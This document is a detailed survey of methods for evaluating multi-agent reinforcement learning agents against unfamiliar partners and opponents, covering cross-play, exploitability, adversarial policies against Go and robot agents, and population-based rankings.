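Across all scenarios, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C third, based on one training run per algorithm and game. For *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, added support for games in which players have different roles, such as predator and prey, and did three runs for each algorithm. A3C, now called ACB, moved from last place to first, and OPRE fell to last. The researchers mainly attribute the change to giving A3C a component that rescales rewards, which only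 V-MPO had used in the first study. If they are right, the original ranking partly reflected the use of this component rather than differences between the algorithms themselves.

Neither version shows that standard methods cope well with unfamiliar players. In the second, every algorithm scored close to random play on the test scenarios for Running With Scissors, Collaborative Cooking and Capture the Flag. The cooking result is partly a failure to learn the game, since no agent in the first version had beaten random play there even with its training partners.

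### The Melting Pot contest

The organisers of a later Melting Pot contest tested entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. Each team could submit up to three entries to the final round, and most entries played 80 episodes of each scenario. According to the organisers, the winning team used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what had earned entries high scores in the contest. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it seemed to require, then fitted a statistical model to estimate each entry's abilities from its successes and failures across scenarios. The top entries were more likely than others to score well when a scenario required no cooperative ability. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates than the top entries for particular forms of cooperation. The researchers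 suspect that at least one leading team had optimised for situations where cooperation brings little advantage.

This evidence is indirect because the estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues recommend improving. A hand-written policy that scores well with hidden players has also coped with them, however it was developed. But its score is almost no help in comparing learning algorithms, which is Melting Pot's purpose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers a contest for agents built on language models.

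Not all Melting Pot results involve play with unseen agents. *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents a method for agents that communicate, reports results on four of the suite's games but omits the test scenarios because it studies cooperation between agents that trained together.

### Joint policy correlation

Cross-play needs no specially made opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, summarised its results in a single number called joint policy correlation. They repeated two-player training several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They paired every player 1 with every player 2 and put the results in a square table. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the total reward of both players, averaged over 100 episodes, when player 1 comes from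 run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$.

Entries on the diagonal belong to pairs that trained together, and all the others belong to strangers. If $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ is the mean of the other entries, the proportion of reward lost with strangers is

$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

One of the test games was laser tag. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam earns a point, and the victim moves to a new starting place without losing any points. On the smallest map, training partners earned 30.44 points between them and strangers earned 20.03, so

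$$R = \frac{30.44 - 20.03}{30.44} = 0.342.$$

The agents lost about a third of their reward just by meeting a player from an identical training run with a different seed.

| Game and map | Training partners, $\bar D$ | Strangers, $\bar O$ | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
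| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two means for the middle map actually give 60.7%, so one of the three published numbers for that map must be slightly off.)

The loss grew as the maps became larger and the players saw a smaller part of them, whereas on the smallest map they could see almost everything. This pattern fits the idea that hidden information makes agents rely more on their training partners' habits, but it doesn't prove it, since map size changed along with visibility. Lanctot and colleagues also present a training method that considerably reduces the laser-tag losses.

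In the gathering game, players collect apples and cannot tag each other. In pathfind, both players earn a point when both have reached their destinations. The researchers explain the small losses by noting that these games need no coordination, so it hardly matters who the other player is. A small loss can therefore mean either that the agents are robust or that the game doesn't test robustness. The same training method failed in laser tag, so it does not produce robust agents in general.

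For games with more players or different roles, Lanctot and colleagues calculate the loss separately for each player. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of players. With four players and five training runs, there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to fill the seats, and all four players trained together in only five of them. Researchers can test a random sample of the other 620.

The formula does not work for zero-sum games such as poker. The players' rewards add up to zero in every entry of the table, so both means are zero and the loss is zero divided by zero. Using only one player's reward doesn't help if the game is symmetric and the agents come from equivalent runs, because whatever one agent loses the other wins, and the average over all pairings is still zero however brittle the agents are.

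Cross-play can still be informative in a zero-sum game if it compares different kinds of agent. In Running With Scissors, Vezhnevets and colleagues played all 120 of their self-play agents, 30 from each of four designs, against one another and against the specialists, over about 20 million games. The top 16 agents all used OPRE or a variant of it. This comparison ranks the designs but does not measure how much any agent would lose to an unseen opponent it was unprepared for.

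### Cross-play in Hanabi

The best-known cross-play results come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The group tries to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A player can spend a shared token to tell a teammate which cards in the teammate's hand have a certain colour or number. The highest score is 25, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that some deck orders make this impossible. A team that makes too many mistakes scores 0.

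Since hints are limited, agents that train together tend to give them extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. A partner from another training run doesn't know this and may play a card that ruins the game.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, measured how much such habits reduce performance. They trained agents with a standard algorithm and varied the size of the entropy bonus, an extra incentive during training to keep actions random. The losses in this table use the same formula as those for laser tag.

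| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Loss | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 37% | 24.48 | 24.45 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 86% | 24.48 | 24.28 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 99% | 24.34 | 24.10 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 99% | 23.32 | 21.27 | 8.8% |

With two players, the two sets of agents have nearly identical self-play scores, 24.51 and 24.48, but their cross-play scores differ by nine points. Self-play scores alone would not have revealed this difference. A different network with the large bonus did slightly better still, with cross-play scores of 24.46, 24.55, 24.30 and 23.59 for two, three, four and five players. The best earlier result for two players was 24.30. Measured by cross-play, Hanabi with two to four players is close to solved.

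A report should give an agent's cross-play score as well as the loss from self-play to cross-play, because an agent can have a small loss and still play badly. Two agents that act completely at random lose nothing when they change partners. In the cooperative game Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so large that the agents no longer learned to play effectively.

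The same paper has a small game in which self-play and cross-play rank the agents in opposite orders. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the reward shown.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that always chooses "first" earns 2, and so does a pair that always chooses "second". If training is equally likely to end in either habit, strangers match half the time and average 0. A pair that always chooses "third" earns only 1 in self-play, but each of its members also earns 1 with any stranger.

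### What a held-out set can miss

A held-out set of opponents covers only the behaviour its makers thought of and managed to produce. The specialists in Running With Scissors each stick to one item, so testing against them does not measure how an agent copes with a player that changes plan halfway through.

Leibo and colleagues ran into the second limit, producing the behaviour, in a game called Commons Harvest: Partnership. Two players have to guard the two entrances of a room together and avoid over-harvesting the apples inside. The researchers wanted to test whether an agent could trust a partner, but knew that it was hard to train agents to trust one another, so they penalised some bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. These bots learned to stay on one side, guard one entrance and take apples only from their half. To another player they look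 like reliable partners, although they have learned nothing about partnership. An agent that works well with them has shown that it can cooperate with unusually predictable partners.

Information can also leak from the test set into training when researchers choose settings such as learning rates. For Running With Scissors, Vezhnevets and colleagues chose these settings by training and evaluating agents against the held-out competitors. The agents in the generalisation test had never met those competitors, but they used the resulting settings. This cannot explain why the standard agents failed, because it should have helped them. It may have inflated OPRE's scores, since OPRE had additional settings to tune. For *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou and colleagues tuned settings using the scores of exploiters, which train on test scenarios, rather than generalisation scores. The test scenarios therefore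 still influenced the settings, but less strongly.

Opponents used for testing may also have been used in training. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) define one set of opponents for training and another for testing, and state that the two may overlap. They describe this as established practice in research on opponent modelling, where the aim is often to recognise which of several known opponents an agent is facing. They also report tests with previously unseen opponents, and only tests of this kind measure generalisation to new opponents.

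### When win rate and return disagree

The choice of score can also change the conclusion. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that OPRE agents trained by self-play earned only part of the average reward that OPRE agents earned by training directly against the specialists, but made up most of the difference when the score was the number of wins. The standard agents did little better than random play on either measure.

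The scoring rule of the game explains the disagreement. Against a rock collector, a player with one extra paper earns about half as much as a player with five, but both results count as one win. The self-play agents had learned to choose the right item but to collect little of it. Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute this to the opponents in training, because collecting a lot of one item is risky against an equally skilled player.

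Win rate shows whether an agent picks the right response, and return shows how much reward it gets from that response. A poker player can win most hands and still lose money overall on a few large pots. Which measure matters more depends on the purpose of the test, but if an author reports only one, the same agent can look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on which it is.

### What cross-play can miss

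Agents trained from different seeds share their algorithm, network and training procedure, so they may also share blind spots. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easily measured proxy for a training method's potential for play with humans. Later results with three-player Hanabi in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) show that the connection can be loose. That paper compares Other-Play with off-belief learning, a method designed to stop agents from developing private conventions. It reports scores for self-play, cross-play and play with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human players.

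| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-belief learning reduced the cross-play loss from 28% to 0.5%, but its agents still scored 36% less with Clone Bot than in self-play. Their advantage over Other-Play was three points in cross-play and less than one point with Clone Bot.

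Some of that drop may be due to Clone Bot playing badly, since even an ideal partner would score less with a bad player than with a good one. The table doesn't include an ideal partner's score with Clone Bot, so we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

The Yokai results of Wolski and colleagues support using cross-play within one algorithm, since differently written training code made no clear difference there. These results don't extend to partners such as Clone Bot, which learned from a different source. Claims about humans or other developers' agents require tests with players of that kind.

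### What a sound report includes

Results from one training run are not enough, because runs with the same settings can turn out very differently. In one of the implementations that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the other five. With only two or three seeds, the researchers could easily have seen mostly good agents or mostly bad ones. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values. The average can then fall between clusters, where hardly any pair scores, so it helps to publish the score for every pair.

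The number of pairings can make results look more precise than they are. Eight agents make 28 different pairs, but if three of the agents are weak, 18 of those pairs contain at least one of them, so the 28 scores are not independent. Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing with another seed of the same implementation when they calculated their margins of error. The 95% confidence interval was 4.61 to 5.17 for partners from the same implementation and 4.75 to 4.94 for partners from different implementations. The intervals overlap, so the data show no clear difference, though a modest one could exist.

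Each Hanabi figure above comes from four training runs, or five for the five-player game. For two players with the small bonus, the cross-play score of 15.45 has a standard error of 1.89, compared with 0.02 for the self-play score. The range within two standard errors is about 11.7 to 19.2. Forkel and colleagues describe a statistically sounder way to estimate these errors, but used the conventional one in this comparison to match earlier work and reduce computing time. A single run took more than 40 hours for two players and more than 100 for five. The large differences in the table are reliable, but the 37% loss is only an approximate figure.

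Researchers sometimes leave out failed runs. Hu and colleagues report cross-play averages both with and without the worst agent. Wolski and colleagues discarded implementations that did badly even in self-play, because they wanted to study coordination between competent players. Both choices are reasonable if the reader knows about them, but a developer who can train only one agent still risks a bad run.

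To interpret a test score, researchers also need to know how much a good player could have scored against the same opponents. The upper limit is the score of a best response, which they approximate by training an agent directly against the test opponents. Melting Pot uses its exploiters for this purpose. The A3C agent's 30.9 against cooperators is far above its training score, and it would look very good without the exploiter's 55.7 for comparison.

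The approximation can fail badly. In one scenario of King of the Hill, in which two teams fight over a central area, the exploiter scored −991.1 while V-MPO agents from self-play scored 627.8. The bots were too strong for an untrained agent to learn from losing to them, whereas the self-play agents had faced opponents that improved along with them. A ceiling that is too low inflates every other agent's relative score. Agapiou and colleagues list more than ten scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play.

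The lower limit, set by a random agent, can also make relative scores misleading in ways that are visible only in the raw scores. In Coins, the random agent does so badly that all the trained agents get high relative scores, although none of them learned to cooperate. In one group of cooking scenarios, the random agent outscored all the other agents by staying out of the way of competent bots.

If an exploiter does badly, that is a reason to try another training method before accepting its score as the ceiling. In the version of Running With Scissors with repeated confrontations, exploiters trained with ACB did no better than random play in any of the first five scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues then trained new exploiters with OPRE, and these scored well.

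## Can a worst-case score replace a set of test opponents?

Researchers can measure how badly an agent would do against the most damaging opponent possible, instead of choosing test opponents. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* argues for such a score on the grounds that an average result depends on the mix of opponents, which developers may have no way to know in advance. For two-player zero-sum games, the standard worst-case score is exploitability.

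### Exploitability and NashConv

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$, the average result for player 1 when both players follow an equilibrium. The exploitability of a policy $\pi_1$ for player 1 is the difference between this value and the policy's worst result:

$$\delta_1(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The minimum covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has built yet. It follows that, for every $\pi_2$,

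$$U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge v - \delta_1(\pi_1).$$

A policy with zero exploitability therefore earns at least the game's value on average against any opponent, seen or unseen. That value may be negative. In the abrupt version of 3-by-3 Dark Hex, the first player's value is 0.384, so a second player with zero exploitability is guaranteed an average of at least −0.384. An agent with such a policy that plays each side half the time will at least break even on average.

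NashConv adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay the same:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi'_i} U_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi)\Big].$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals $\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)$. The value $v$ cancels out, so NashConv can be computed without first solving the game. If both players of rock-paper-scissors always choose paper, each could gain 1 by switching to scissors, so NashConv is 2. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, which here is 1. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) use the same name for the undivided sum, so published figures can differ by a factor of two.

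NashConv also works for general-sum games and for more than two players. A score of zero still means that the policies form an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee how well they will do against new opponents.

### What the score misses

Exploitability doesn't measure how well an agent takes advantage of a weak opponent. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Uniform play earns 0 on average, while always playing paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 but loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors. A player can compromise by playing paper with probability $p$ and choosing uniformly otherwise, which earns $0.4p$ per round on average but loses $p$ in the worst case.

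A better compromise is to move probability from scissors to paper and leave the probability of rock unchanged, because scissors is the worst reply to this opponent.

| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Average against this opponent | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (uniform, with paper mixed in at $p$ = 1/3) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

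The third policy earns twice as much as the second at the same risk. Playing rock some of the time protects it, because rock beats the scissors an adversary would use against paper.

Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a worst-case opponent beats both every time. They trained an agent for 100,000 episodes on Leduc poker, the miniature game with a six-card deck, and its NashConv was 4.78, no better than the 4.74 for random play.

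They also played the trained agent against a policy very close to equilibrium. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response could have won. In Liar's Dice, the share was 87%. An equilibrium policy can profit from an opponent's mistakes without being designed to exploit them, but how much it profits depends on the game and the mistakes.

### Safe exploitation in poker

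Poker researchers have looked for policies that earn more from weak opponents while limiting the risk. Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response in 2008. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe it as the solution to a modified game. With probability $q$, the agent faces the fixed opponent it expects. Otherwise it faces a rational opponent who knows how the agent is choosing its policy. The agent cannot tell which one it has met, so it chooses the policy that maximises

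$$q \times (\text{gain against the expected opponent}) - (1-q) \times (\text{exploitability}),$$

where the gain is whatever it earns above the game's value.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is uniform play if $q$ is below 5/9 and pure paper if $q$ is above 5/6. Between those values, it is the 1/3, 2/3, 0 policy from the table. Varying $q$ gives the best available trade-offs between gain and exploitability. The limit on losses holds even if the agent's model of its opponent is wrong, but the gain depends on the model being roughly right.

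Over many hands, an agent can also take risks that its earlier gains would cover. Milec and colleagues summarise a method by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm in which the agent tracks how much the opponent's mistakes have been worth and never risks more than that. If they have been worth two chips, the agent can use a policy with an exploitability of up to two chips on the next hand.

Large games make this harder, because a program can search only a few moves ahead. Earlier methods assumed perfect play beyond that point, so they could not plan for the opponent's later mistakes. Milec and colleagues use the model of the opponent there too. They tested this in Leduc poker against an opponent that only checks or folds in the first betting round and only bets or calls in the second. Their method, set to rely fully on its model, won 2.3 per game, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Against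 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the difference was small, at 2.54 compared with 2.48. The agent was given each opponent's strategy in advance, so these tests measure how well it used a model, not how well it could learn one from play.

Ranking training methods by exploitability can also give the opposite order from ranking them by winnings. In the Leduc experiments of Lanctot and colleagues (2017), neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past best responses, eventually reached lower exploitability than their own method, which trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. But their method earned more against a fixed set of test players.

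### Estimating the worst case in large games

Calculating a worst-case score exactly requires going through the entire game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and the no-limit version has about $10^{160}$. Researchers therefore freeze the agent they want to test, which turns the game into a single-agent problem, and search for a policy that beats it.

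Any attacker found in this way gives a lower bound on how much the agent can lose. If it wins 3 per game on average, the best possible attacker wins at least 3. If it wins nothing, the agent may be robust, or the attacker may not have been good enough.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a poker attacker that needs little computation. It can look up how the frozen bot would play any hand, and it uses this to perform exact Bayesian inference about the bot's hidden cards. At the start of each deal, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the bot could hold. After each action by the bot, it multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the bot would take that action with those cards, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one.

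The attacker then picks its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the bot may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker wins half the time if the cards are shown. Checking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the bot would fold 40% of its hands to a bet of 10, and the attacker would still win half the time against the rest, betting is worth

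$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 10) = 7,$$

so the attacker bets.

Lisý and Bowling used this method on four bots built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed bots of 2016. Results are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. All four bots lost more than 3,180 per hand, over four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. In the competition, the margins in matches between the top three were all less than 24. Act1, which finished third, was less exploitable than Slumbot, which had beaten it.

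These bots computed their strategies in a simplified game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to translating real bets into the simplified game. Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that grouping cards mattered more, since the attacker won most of its money with bet sizes that the simplified game included. They also tested a bot that distinguished every hand but whose simplified game included few bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, the attacker lost 536 per hand, which made the bot look safe, although a true best response would have won 90. With 56 betting options, the attacker won 2,403 per hand, which showed that the bot was very exploitable.

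Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with reinforcement learning. Their attacker learns to estimate the value of positions and searches ahead, using the frozen agent's policy to infer what hidden information it might have. In small games, where the true NashConv could be computed, the neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of it. They also compared the attacker with local best response on three very simple strategies in a simplified form of no-limit poker. The learned attacker found 99% of the exploitability of random play, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 99% and the learned attacker 69%, because local best response assumes exactly that behaviour.

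Learning an attack is slow. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, whereas the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds. It can also fail completely. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same agent after 100,000. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker could not learn because it never won a game against the stronger version.

### Adversaries trained against a frozen agent

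*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) applied the same idea to simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversary trained against a fixed version of the runner won 86% of the time, with less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had. The adversary never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

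To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a false, unchanging observation of its opponent's position. This "blind" runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary in 99% of games, which showed that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. Opponents that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. The attack was less effective in other games. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, it beat one victim 88% of the time but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others.

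Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then forgot how to deal with the normal blocker. Training it against both opponents reduced the forgetting. The researchers then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner.

The Go attacks by Wang and colleagues followed a similar course. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without searching ahead. The researchers then added a fixed rule about passing to block this trick, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained against the protected program, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures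 the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Without training against them, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

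KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* covers later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first of these two alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table shows how newly trained or retrained adversaries did against each program. More search makes the program stronger but slower.

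| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

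Searching more positions helps, but searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The defences also made attacks require more computing power. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, which limits how many rounds developers can run.

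The nine rounds also show how a weak attacker can make an agent look safe. Three of the intermediate versions of KataGo did fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all three. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that those versions were no more robust than the last version, and that their own adversaries had got stuck during training.

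Since Go hides nothing, an agent that is brittle in poker or Stratego may also have weaknesses unrelated to hidden information.

### Agents that beat one another in a circle

The Go results also expose a problem with ranking agents by their matches. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. If each of these results were certain, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the row player's payoffs would be:

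| | KataGo | Amateur | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Amateur** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Adversary** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The Elo system, used in chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If all three play one another equally often, they get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest in every pairing, even though the same player wins that pairing every time.

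The ranking also depends on who enters. Suppose somebody adds a copy of the adversary. KataGo now has one win and two losses, for an average of −1/3, and the amateur has two wins and one loss, for an average of +1/3. The amateur therefore ranks above KataGo, although nobody's play has changed.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to deal with such copies. It treats the table as a game in which each side picks an agent to play for it. Let $A_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s payoff against agent $j$, and let $p$ be an equilibrium of this game, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several. Agent $i$'s score is

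$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j,$$

its average result against the equilibrium mixture. In the original table, the mixture gives each agent a probability of 1/3. With a copied adversary, KataGo and the amateur keep 1/3 each while the two adversaries get 1/6 each. All scores are zero in both cases, so the copy makes no difference.

A related measure, effective diversity, comes from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), also by Balduzzi and colleagues. It describes a whole group of agents:

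$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0).$$

For the three Go players, $d$ = 3 × (1/3 × 1/3 × 1) = 1/3, and adding the copy does not change it. If a perfect player joined and beat all three, the equilibrium would put all its probability on that player, and $d$ would fall to zero. Effective diversity therefore counts differences only among agents that the equilibrium gives some probability, so players who all lose to one player who beats them all add nothing to it, however differently they play.

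Nash averaging has a similar limitation. With the perfect player in the table, it would give KataGo, the amateur and the adversary the same score of −1. Both measures also depend on which players are in the table, so KataGo would have looked unbeatable before anyone had trained the adversary.

### Scoring both at once: repeated rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) combines an average score with a worst-case one. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, so a player can learn its opponent's habits while trying to hide its own. The opponents are 43 bots from programming contests held around 2000. Some always play rock or repeat a fixed sequence, while others try to predict their opponent's next move.

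An agent's population return is its average result per match against a bot chosen at random. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to the bot that beats it by the most. The overall score is population return minus within-population exploitability, weighted equally. Lanctot and colleagues note that other weights may suit other purposes.

| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Overall score |
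|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second contest | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot, winner of the first | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained against the bots and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Phasenbott, a contest entry | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniform random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
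| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Phasenbott earns more than Chinchilla on average but ranks below it, because one bot beats Phasenbott by more than 100 points per match. Greenberg has the best return and almost no measured exploitability, so these goals conflict less here than in a single round. A player with 1,000 rounds can work out what its opponent is doing before taking many risks.

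Random play has zero exploitability, so the measured 9.3 is noise from picking the worst of 43 averages. When the researchers measured a random bot over 1,000 matches per pairing, the figure fell to 1.2. Testing the bots only against each other also leaves many weaknesses undetected. Their average exploitability was 316 within the population, but 420 when measured with attackers trained separately against each bot.

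PopRL scored its 258 against the same 43 bots it trained on, so that figure does not measure play against unseen opponents. A separate experiment measured this with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. IMPALA agents trained against 33 bots earned 120 to 130 per match against the other ten, averaged over 50 splits, compared with 220 when they trained and tested on all 43. The best IMPALA agent trained only against another learner of the same kind earned 16.4. Its within-population exploitability was just 9.3, the same as random play, so judged by the worst-case score alone, it would have ranked close to the contest winners.

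## Why does training agents together produce brittle policies?

Agents that learn together can become brittle for at least six reasons, and several may apply in the same game. The agents may meet too few situations, cycle between strategies, fail to master strategies that take many steps, draw the wrong lesson from a loss, settle on one of several incompatible equilibria, or form beliefs about hidden information that are accurate against only one opponent. Experiments have isolated the effects of narrow experience, long strategies, incompatible equilibria and beliefs that fit only one opponent. The evidence for cycling and wrong lessons is mostly inferential.

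### Narrow experience

In self-play, an agent reaches only the positions that its partners help to create. As the agents adapt to each other's habits, which researchers call co-adaptation, they visit fewer kinds of position and get no practice in the others.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which narrow experience is the only obstacle to playing well with new partners. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. An odd-numbered bulb then lights for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. He can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a convention. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice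 used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

The researchers then tested the idea in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen and nothing is hidden. Ten agents trained in ordinary self-play. Another ten also trained only with themselves, but started each episode from a position that had come up when two agents from this second group played together. The researchers collected new positions ten times during training. No agent learned while playing with another, so the agents could not develop shared conventions.

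| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: strangers | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed nearly all of the loss with strangers. In the other two kitchens, the loss fell from 118 points to 71 and from 104 to 44, so narrow experience explains only part of it. The starting positions also came from games among the same ten agents that later served as strangers, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause of the failure than about how well these agents would do with new partners.

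Varied starts helped much less in kitchens with hidden information, such as a recipe that only one cook could see. In six such kitchens, ordinary self-play agents lost between 138 and 220 points when paired with strangers. Varied starts cut the loss to 54 in one kitchen, but it stayed between 138 and 230 in the other five.

A fixed opponent can narrow an agent's experience even more than self-play does. An early study, *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), used a game in which an attacker tries to move pieces up a board with levels numbered 0 to $K$. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches the top. If $n_i$ is the number of pieces on level $i$, the danger of a position is

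$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\, 2^{-(K-i)}.$$

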